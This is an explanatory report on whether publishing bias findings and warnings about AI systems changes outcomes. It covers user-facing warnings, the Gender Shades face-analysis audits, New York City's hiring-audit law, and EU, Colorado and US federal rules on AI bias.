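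DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this directly, since their chatbot argued for the economists' view. Their partisan warnings also slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots. Orchinik and Rand found that trust fell by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which was not significant. That is reassuring, but every chatbot in their experiments was meant to persuade people. They didn't test whether people who had read the warning would later ignore good advice.

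A precise notice should do less damage. If a developer warns that a chatbot gives unequal help with political essays, a teacher has no reason to doubt its answers about chemistry.

### What is a warning for?

A warning that doesn't reduce a model's influence can still help people decide whether to use the model, which is one reason for developers to give it. Someone warned that a chatbot flatters its users could ask a friend instead, even if they couldn't resist the flattery. In Ibrahim's experiment, the stronger labels made people less likely to say they would use the chatbot again, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, although the labels didn't clearly change what people thought about their quarrels.

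To help people choose a chatbot, a warning has to distinguish one product from another. Nearly identical warnings under ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give a school no reason to prefer one. The school would learn more from scores on the same test, such as how often each model gives girls and boys stereotyped answers. None of these experiments let people choose between two chatbots with different scores, so it isn't known how many would use the information. A warning can also put people off a useful tool. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, even though the chatbot had been giving them the economists' view.

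Choice is also worth little to people who don't pick the tool, such as pupils and job applicants.

A developer may also owe people information about a known bias whether or not they can do anything with it. Patients generally expect a doctor to tell them about a serious risk of an operation even if they would have the operation anyway, because it is their body. Similarly, a woman has a good claim to know that a chatbot she relies on suggests lower salaries for women, even if experiments show that warnings don't make biased text less persuasive.

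A warning apparently doesn't have to be true to reduce a chatbot's influence. A developer that wanted only to do that could tell each user that the chatbot was biased against their party, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did. But users' right to know requires a true warning, so a developer that respected them would tell them all what it had measured, even if that had less effect on their opinions.

A warning may make people feel safer than they are. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that labels offer "a false sense of protection", though they didn't measure whether people felt protected. To be honest about its limits, the school's notice could add that pupils may be influenced by a slanted suggestion even when they know about the slant, and that they should write down their own view first. Mor Naaman, one of Williams-Ceci's co-authors, told Science News that he does this before turning to AI.

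The same evidence supports treating a warning as only a stopgap when the developer could reduce the bias. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the résumé study, believes people should keep thinking critically when they work with AI, but doesn't want to put all the responsibility on them.

Williams-Ceci's team told some participants about the bias only after they had finished their essays, too late to change its effect on their opinions. These participants still learned that some of the arguments in their essays might not have been their own.

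## What else can publishing bias findings change?

Publishing bias scores can help pupils who never read them. If a head teacher compares two chatbots and buys the less biased one, or if the developer fixes the bias to keep the school as a customer, the pupils get better answers whether or not a warning would have worked on them. Publication may therefore do more by influencing the people who buy, build and regulate models than by informing ordinary users.

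### Who might act on a published finding

Deployers can often do the most about a published bias. A bank that learns a model serves Spanish speakers badly can buy a different one or correct the fault in its own product. But the finding has to concern a use close to the bank's own, and the bank needs a reason to care, such as losing customers over the bias. An employer has less reason to care about a bias against job applicants, because rejected applicants rarely find out about it.

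Buyers can compare products only if someone has run the same test on all of them. A school can't compare OpenAI's name test with Anthropic's BBQ scores, for example. Where comparable scores exist, developers may compete to improve them if enough customers would switch. Raman and colleagues expect disclosure to create some market pressure, but think it will be too weak without regulation.

Journalists can embarrass a company into acting, but they need a named product and a result that readers can understand. "The software gets one in three Black women wrong" makes a better headline than a net stereotype rate of 0.15%. Regulators need legal power over the company, and they need staff who can judge the evidence.

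Publication can also help employees who already want to fix a bias, since it is easier to ask a manager for time when customers are complaining about a published figure. They still need enough authority to change the model or delay a release. Some of the benefit may come before anyone outside the company reads the result. Raman and colleagues argue that a company that has to disclose its biases also has to confront them.

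### Face analysis before and after a public audit

The best-known evidence that publication works comes from Gender Shades, a study of software that guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft and IBM, as well as Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii. They compared the results for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. They sent the paper to the companies in December 2017 and published the results, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

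*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The gap in the table is the difference in error rates, in percentage points, between the group the software worked worst for and the group it worked best for.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
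|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, though the software still worked worst for this group. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

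In August 2018, the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, had gaps much like those of the named companies in May 2017, which makes it hard to believe that the gaps were closing by themselves across the industry. This doesn't prove that naming caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Five companies is also a very small sample, and the researchers didn't choose at random which ones to name.

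It is also unclear which part of the process had the effect. IBM had updated results ready when the original study came out, so a private warning with a publication date may have been enough. But Kairos still had a gap of 22.5 points after engaging publicly with the findings, which suggests that knowing about the problem doesn't fix it quickly.

The improvement may also be narrower than it looks. The researchers had not released their test photographs, but the Gender Shades paper gave enough information for a company to rebuild the set and tune its software to it. The companies could also have concentrated on the task they expected someone to test again. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 algorithms, many of which were built for a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for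 Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A company that fixes the published fault may leave related faults unfixed. Similarly, the speech models that Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues trained on one bias test improved only inconsistently outside that test.

Shareholders also cited Gender Shades when they asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft paused sales to the police. These decisions came during nationwide protests over racial justice, so the study was only part of the reason for them.

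### New York lets employers decide whether the law applies

New York City tried to make publication compulsory with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Under the law, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page.

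The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The rule is a loose form of demographic parity. The shortlisting model in the earlier example would fail the rule with a ratio of 0.69, even though it met equalised odds.

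In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to search for these audits as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

We can't tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, the city's rules count a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides a conclusion reached another way.

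Suppose two firms buy the same program and it gives the same applicant a score of 40 out of 100. One firm treats the score as the most important factor, so it needs an audit. The other says it gives the score and the interview equal weight, so it doesn't need one. The applicant can't see how each firm weighs the score, and neither can a researcher who finds no audit on the second firm's website. The public therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

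Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered. Wright and colleagues would remove most of employers' discretion to decide whether the law applies by covering any system that gives applicants a score or ranking, no matter how the employer says it uses the result.

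### What the published audits left out

The law also leaves employers with good reason to hide a bad result. Rejected applicants could use a published ratio in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost the company far more than the fine for publishing nothing. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a company can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating this law.

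Employers seem to respond to this incentive. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, people who worked on audits said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with two ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

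Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later assembled a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits, 53% of which contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that low ratios are rare, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. It also shows that some employers publish unfavourable results.

Many of the audits were too poor to be of much use either way. In 83% of them, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left those applicants out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and half of the applicants in the group with the highest selection rate. The published ratio of the two rates would be 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown race were all Black and all rejected, the true ratio would be 0.6, and if the tool had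 selected all 50, it would be about 1.27.

Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the audits that gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they resembled the known applicants, the figure would fall to 28%, which is still high for documents meant to reassure people.

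Some audits used no real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too few past cases, and in at least one audit, a computer generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores tend to be equal across groups no matter how biased the real tool is. Employers can also pool data with other users of the same tool, so a firm may post an audit that includes little or no data from its own hiring.

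Progress is also hard to track. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old result. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend that laws like this one require a central public collection, a standard format and permanent copies. Without these, buyers can't compare tools and journalists can't report that a tool is getting worse.

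### Weak enforcement

The department that enforces the law relies mainly on complaints, but most applicants have no way of knowing they have something to complain about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

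The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. An employer that judged its odds of getting caught from these figures, at most 1 in 17, would expect to pay no more than about $32,000 a year, even if the city always imposed the maximum fine. That is a small amount for a large company to pay to keep a damaging number from being used in court.

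The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train staff, handle complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could help with the problem of discretion, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use a ranking can question the claim that the ranking hardly matters. But employers would still initially decide whether the law covered them.

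City politicians have since turned to AI more broadly, but this has not yet given applicants better audits. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (September 2026) uses Local Law 144 as an example of cities acting on their own without a comprehensive national law. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes the city as moving from warnings about AI to a more concrete strategy for regulating its effects on workers and consumers.

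### Seeing a problem without the power to fix it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2016 that transparency is a poor substitute for accountability, because seeing a problem changes little unless someone has the power to act on it. Raman and colleagues draw on their work when they warn that disclosure may not prevent harm without context and a means of redress. Disclosure can add to the harm if it exposes sensitive information or takes too much effort to use.

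In New York, a job applicant who finds and understands a hiring tool's audit may learn that the tool selects Hispanic women at 0.7 times the rate of white men. The employer's notice has to explain how to request another process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. If the employer doesn't offer one, the applicant can only accept the tool or give up on the job. Even an applicant who had a choice couldn't compare the options, because employers don't have to publish the same figures for human reviewers, who may be more biased.

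The people who acted on Gender Shades had more power than applicants do. Microsoft and IBM could change their own software, and their customers could buy from someone else. Publication seems more likely to work when it reaches people with this kind of power, and applicants don't gain it by getting more documents to read.

This objection can be overstated, though. Wright and colleagues think Local Law 144 is most likely to do good inside companies, by making employers pause, measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law. Applicants had no power over that decision, and it is unclear whether they benefited, since nobody knows how fair the replacement was.

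### How disclosure can backfire

A company that looks harder for bias will usually find more of it. Suppose two developers have equally biased models, each with a serious gap in 5% of tasks. If one tests 10 tasks, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one gap. If the other tests 100, it is almost certain to find one. If both publish only their failures, the more careful developer looks worse and may test less next time. A common set of tests would prevent this. Without one, developers could at least publish how many tasks they tested.

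Companies can also choose a measure that makes their results look better. IBM ran its own version of the Gender Shades test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, whereas the researchers counted every answer. IBM's figure might be right for customers who discard uncertain answers, but those who use every answer would see an error rate nearly five times as high.

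Some companies treat a narrow test as proof that a product is fair. One hiring-tool vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but Gerchick and colleagues noted that the public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. A different auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though the race or sex of most applicants was unknown.

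American consumer law offers some protection against such claims. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software was free of gender and racial bias. Under the settlement, IntelliVision may not misrepresent how well its software works for different groups, and it needs reliable tests to support its claims. A chatbot developer that advertised a model as "unbiased" based on one benchmark could face a similar accusation.

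But the IntelliVision case does little to encourage honest disclosure. A company that makes no claims about bias can't make a false one, so the safest response may be to say nothing. If companies had to publish specified results, they would lose that option, and the rule against deception would then discourage them from making the results look better than they are.

The most serious risk is that developers disclose biases instead of fixing them. An employer that posts an audit with poor results has met its duties under Local Law 144, and a developer could similarly publish a salary gap in a system card and do nothing more. Wright and colleagues suggest a legal minimum for the ratios, but admit that any minimum would be arbitrary and blunt. For chatbots, it might be better to require developers to publish, beside each serious bias, what they will do about it and when they will test again.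 A developer could still decide that a fix would do more harm than good, but it would have to explain why.

### What carries over to chatbots

Neither case concerns chatbots. Gender Shades tested systems on a task with a right answer, so anyone could understand a 34-point gap, and few people would defend it. Chatbots do thousands of tasks, often with no right answer, and the direction of a bias can depend on how the user reveals their race. Researchers will therefore seldom have a result as simple or shocking, although a gap in salary advice probably comes closest.

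Like the face-analysis companies, chatbot developers sell directly comparable products to the same customers and can update a model for everyone at once, so an outside audit of several named chatbots is more promising than a law that leaves each employer to publish its own report. An outside audit also prevents a developer from escaping comparison by dropping a test, as OpenAI did when it left the name test out of the GPT-6 Astra card.

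Much the same problem of discretion would arise if an employer used a chatbot to rank résumés. A manager could say that the ranking was only one factor, even though the participants in Wilson's experiment followed biased recommendations very closely. A duty that applied to the chatbot regardless of what the manager said about using it would be harder to avoid.

Researchers could also test the effect of publication much better than anyone has so far. Suppose they found 40 separate biases in popular chatbots, published 20 chosen at random, and tested all 40 again six months later. If developers had fixed 14 of the published biases and 5 of the others, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, assuming the fixes were independent. They might not be, since one round of retraining could fix several biases at once. The researchers would also have to withhold 20 biases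 from users for six months, so they should publish any dangerous ones immediately and randomize only the rest.

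## What does the law require?

As of December 2026, developers of ordinary chatbots have few legal duties about fairness. The European Union has written detailed rules on monitoring and disclosing bias, but mainly for AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Most of those rules start in December 2027. The United States has no general federal law on bias in AI, so Americans rely on older laws against discrimination, state laws, and the conditions the government sets when it buys software.

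| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who has to monitor? | Who receives information? | Does it apply to an ordinary chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: chatbots | In force | Nobody | Users, who learn that they are talking to an AI | Yes |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | In force | Developers of the most advanced models, for "systemic" risks | Regulators and companies that build on the model | Yes, through its model |
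| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Very large platforms and search engines | Regulators, auditors and the public | Only as part of such a service |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Mostly postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | The company that sells the system | Deployers and regulators; applicants learn only that AI was involved | Only if someone adapts it to a high-risk use |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Starts 1 January 2027 unless a court delays it | No duty to prevent discrimination | People affected by a decision | Only if it materially influences a major decision |
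| US memorandum M-26-04 | In force until December 2027 | Agency staff can report bad answers | Federal agencies | Only if an agency buys it |
| China's generative AI rules | In force | The company that offers the service | The authorities | Yes |
| H.R. 8094 and New Jersey's A5607 | Proposals | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Not yet |

### Ordinary chatbots in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, but not general chatbots. A chatbot developer's main duty to users, which the European Commission says has applied since 2 August 2026, is to make sure they know when they are dealing with an AI. The Act doesn't require OpenAI to tell users how ChatGPT's answers vary with their names.

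The Act also regulates general-purpose models, which chatbots run on. Since August 2025, the developer of a new model has had to keep technical records, including any methods it used to detect bias in its training data, and show them to the regulator on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. If a developer knew that its model served Spanish speakers badly, that would probably count as a limitation. But these rules don't require developers to report results for each group, and they give ordinary users no right to the information. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model is among the most advanced.

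Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Latham & Watkins notes that they have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and to national authorities. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers large-scale harm to fundamental rights, which can include discrimination. But the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and that phrase describes stereotyping poorly. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the oldest model wrote the most stereotyped stories, so a developer could argue that stereotyping shrinks as models improve and isn't specific to advanced ones. A regulator could reply that the definition also mentions a model's reach, and that a small bias does more harm in a model used by hundreds of millions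 of people.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. An early draft also listed large-scale discrimination. In the final version, signatories have to consider risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, only when they look for further systemic risks. A company could therefore follow the Code, decide that its model's biases didn't pose a systemic risk, and do nothing more about them.

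In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most chatbots whose maker also trained the model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. The office can order a company to keep its data, explain its system and admit inspectors. A company that refuses could owe up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or up to €5 million a day if its annual turnover were €36.5 billion. But these powers do little for fairness while so few fairness duties apply to ordinary chatbots.

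The Digital Services Act, an older law, does more to cover chatbots built into very large platforms and search engines. The companies that run these services must assess at least once a year how they could harm fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. They must reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and publish reports. The European Union confirmed in the Omnibus that these duties are the starting point for assessing AI built into such services. Google Search is one of them, so Google must consider whether its AI-written search answers discriminate. This is probably the closest EU law comes to requiring companies to monitor an ordinary chatbot for bias, though companies choose the tests.

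### Hiring tools from December 2027

The EU had planned to apply its rules for high-risk AI from August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

Suppose a software company in Madrid builds a résumé-screening product on an American developer's language model, and a hotel chain uses the product to choose whom to interview. Under the Act, the Madrid company is the provider of a high-risk system, the hotel chain is the system's deployer, and the American developer is the provider of the model.

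From December 2027, the Madrid company will have to examine its data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and correct them. The European Commission's *Article 13* page says that the company's instructions to the hotel chain must describe the product's accuracy and limitations and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. Including performance for particular groups seems appropriate for almost any hiring tool. But the Act doesn't specify which of the rival standards of fairness to use, so the company could report that the tool's error rates were equal and leave out that the tool selected 45% of one group and 31% of another.

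The Madrid company must also keep monitoring the product after the sale. Article 72, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, requires it to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the product's performance throughout its lifetime. The hotel chain can supply the data. This is the clearest legal statement of the duty to keep testing after release, but it applies to the company that sells the finished product, which may not have developed the model.

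According to Taylor Wessing, deployers such as the hotel chain must also tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them, and must tell their own workers before using it in the workplace. An applicant will therefore learn that the hotel chain used software to read the résumé. The chain won't have to tell the applicant that the software selects fewer people from the applicant's group, even if the instructions include this information.

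Products already on the market are exempt from the high-risk rules until their designs change significantly, and companies can keep selling them to new customers. The Madrid company could launch its product in November 2027 and still be selling it in 2029 without meeting the new duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs haven't changed. The exemption could encourage companies to keep an old model in a product, since replacing it might count as a significant change, even though newer models have often been less biased.

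### When is a bias an incident?

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to national regulators. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could count even if no one is physically injured. The reporting duty is broader than the American rule on warnings after a sale, which concerns harm to persons or property.

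It is unclear when the reporting duty starts in practice. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the date as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't change it. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a provider can hardly be sure before then that its system is high-risk. Article 72 has the same problem, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

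According to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a provider must report an incident once it has established that the AI caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. This timetable suits an injury that happens on a particular day better than a bias, which usually becomes apparent gradually. Suppose the hotel chain's software selects 16% of men and 14% of equally qualified women. After 1,000 applicants of each sex, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. After 5,000 of each, it would do so only about one time in 200. The Madrid company becomes aware of a gap somewhere between those two points, but the Act doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. Someone also has to decide whether the gap is unlawful, which can take a court several years.

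The report goes to a regulator, not to rejected applicants. National equality bodies, which enforce discrimination law, can request documents about the system from the regulator, but they have to know enough to ask for them. An equality body that knew about the gap could look for the applicants affected by it.

### What must the model's developer tell the others?

The American developer in this example must make a written agreement with the Madrid company that specifies the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. Makers of free, open-source software components are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models aren't, even if they give the model away.

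Now suppose the hotel chain sets up a general chatbot to screen résumés instead of buying a screening product. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the chain becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's original provider must then give the chain technical documents, access for testing, and the chatbot's "known limitations and failure modes". If OpenAI had tested how ChatGPT ranked matching résumés under different names, the chain should be able to get the results.

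But the original provider is exempt from this duty if it "has clearly specified" that its system must not become a high-risk one. This is fair to a developer that keeps recruiters away. But a developer could also put the ban in its usage policy, not enforce it and keep the money that recruiters pay. The hotel chain would then have all the duties of a provider without the information to carry them out. Regulators could prevent this by asking whether the developer had enforced its ban, although the text requires only a clear statement of one.

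### Using data on race to find bias

A developer that wants to know whether Black users get worse answers may need data on users' race. EU privacy law generally prohibits companies from using data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation without explicit consent or another special justification. The AI Act used to offer such a justification only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added and which is already in force, extends it to other developers and deployers, including those of ordinary chatbots, when they need the data to find and correct a bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's health, safety or rights.

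The conditions are strict: the company must show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. It must also secure the data, record why it needed them, keep other parties from seeing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends. European data-protection authorities had asked for such limits in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

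Name tests use invented data, so under the first condition a chatbot developer can't analyse real users' race to learn what a name test would show. But name tests miss bias that comes from people's dialect or choice of topics, so the developer would have a good reason to use real data to look for it. It could ask volunteers for explicit consent instead of relying on Article 4a. The article is more useful to a developer that wants to infer race from conversations it already has, because asking everyone would be impractical. But the ban on sharing the data prevents outside researchers from using it to check the company's analysis.

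Article 4a is only a permission. For ordinary chatbots, the text states that it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, so it gives developers who would rather not know about bias no new reason to check.

### Compensation for biased decisions

From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue over faulty software, which it treats as a product. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Discrimination does not create liability by itself, according to the directive's introduction. If a chatbot gave women worse medical advice and one of them became seriously ill as a result, she might have a claim under the directive for her illness. Someone who lost a job interview because of a biased ranking would have no such claim and would have to rely on discrimination law.

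Discrimination law traditionally applies to employers, but an American lawsuit is testing whether it also applies to companies that make hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through a screening platform made by the software company Workday. Every application failed, often within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers.

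Federal discrimination laws apply to employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. In July 2024 a California district court decided that Workday, a software vendor, wasn't an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates, which would make Workday their agent. The judge wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

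The court dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. It allowed a claim of disparate impact, which means a practice harms one group more than another without a good enough justification, regardless of intent. According to Law and the Workplace, the court relied on the number and speed of the rejections and on Mobley's allegation that Workday had trained its system on biased data.

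These rulings let the case go ahead but don't establish that the software was biased. Mobley filed a third amended complaint in March 2026. The court has also approved a notice to people who might join the case and ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, which estimates that the case could include millions of applicants. Raman and colleagues want developers to publish such lists routinely, so that people like Mobley don't need a lawsuit to get them.

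Even if Mobley wins, the developer of a language model may still not be liable. Workday might count as the employers' agent because they gave it the job of screening applicants. If a company like Workday built its product on a general-purpose model, the model's developer would have supplied one component without agreeing to screen anyone. The court's reasoning therefore fits the seller of a hiring tool much better than the model's developer.

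Disparate impact law also gives companies mixed incentives to test for bias, because the results can help them correct it but may become evidence against them. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue, but rejected applicants are now less likely to get help from the federal government.

### Colorado drops its duty to prevent discrimination

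Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI Act, which for two years seemed likely to be the strongest American law on AI bias. The Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, companies would also have had to run risk management programmes, assess their systems every year and notify the state's attorney general of discrimination.

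Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. In May 2026, weeks before its start date, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* describes two earlier delays, as well as a lawsuit from Elon Musk, a federal injunction and an intervention by the Justice Department. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge from Musk's company xAI delays it.

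Colorado's new law does not require companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out. When automated tools "materially influence" major decisions about people, companies must instead keep records and give those people information, including an explanation of the decision. The law does not cover a chatbot used for recipes, but it would probably cover a lender that relied on the same chatbot to assess applicants. As in New York City, a company could try to avoid the law by playing down how much its software influenced decisions.

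An explanation can help one person without revealing a bias. Suppose a lender tells a Black applicant that the software gave a low score because of a short employment history. The applicant can correct the record if it is wrong. But the explanation doesn't show whether the software penalises short employment histories more heavily than it should, or whether Black applicants lose more loans than white applicants as a result. Someone would have to compare many applicants to find out, and the duty to make that comparison each year ended with the old law.

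The new law keeps a useful rule that developers and deployers can't use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Without this rule, a large developer could make every small lender accept liability for a fault in the model. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If each of 500 affected applicants counted as a separate violation, a company could owe $10 million, a much stronger incentive than New York City's fines.

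Two other American bills, the federal transparency bill H.R. 8094 and New Jersey's A5607, are still proposals and impose no duties. H.R. 8094 will lapse and have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### The federal government as a customer

The federal government has used its power as a buyer to promote a different idea of bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke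 AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the order counts "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideologies it is meant to exclude.

Instructions for agencies followed in December 2025, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04. An agency that wants to buy a language model must ask the seller for at least four things:

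- the policy on acceptable use;
- a model, system or data card;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles.

The agency may also ask the seller how it tested for bias and what the results were. The memorandum's example is testing pairs of prompts on political topics, which is how Anthropic measures even-handedness. The agency may also ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters, and comparisons of its performance in several languages.

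Because the bias results are optional, a seller might satisfy the minimum list with a card that doesn't report any. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, has no section on bias. The agency would still have to decide whether it had enough information to judge the model against the two principles, and could ask for more.

Agencies also had to set up a process by March 2026 for their own staff to report answers that break the principles, such as politically slanted ones. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. But individual complaints, whether from staff or ordinary users, are a poor way to find a small average bias.

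The rules cover only what agencies buy, and they exempt national security systems. Agencies don't have to apply the rules to free, open-source models, but they should still check those models. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies have begun to carry it out, and in May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the two principles for its own purchasing. The rules may also affect the public, since a developer that retrains a model to win government contracts may sell the same model to other customers.

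### Whose idea of bias?

The federal order and Colorado's 2024 Act both targeted biased AI, but the order is meant to protect people from a developer's political opinions, while the Act was meant to protect them from losing jobs, loans or housing because of their race, sex or other characteristics. Colorado has since repealed its duty, but the EU's high-risk rules and the disparate impact claim in Mobley's case address much the same concern.

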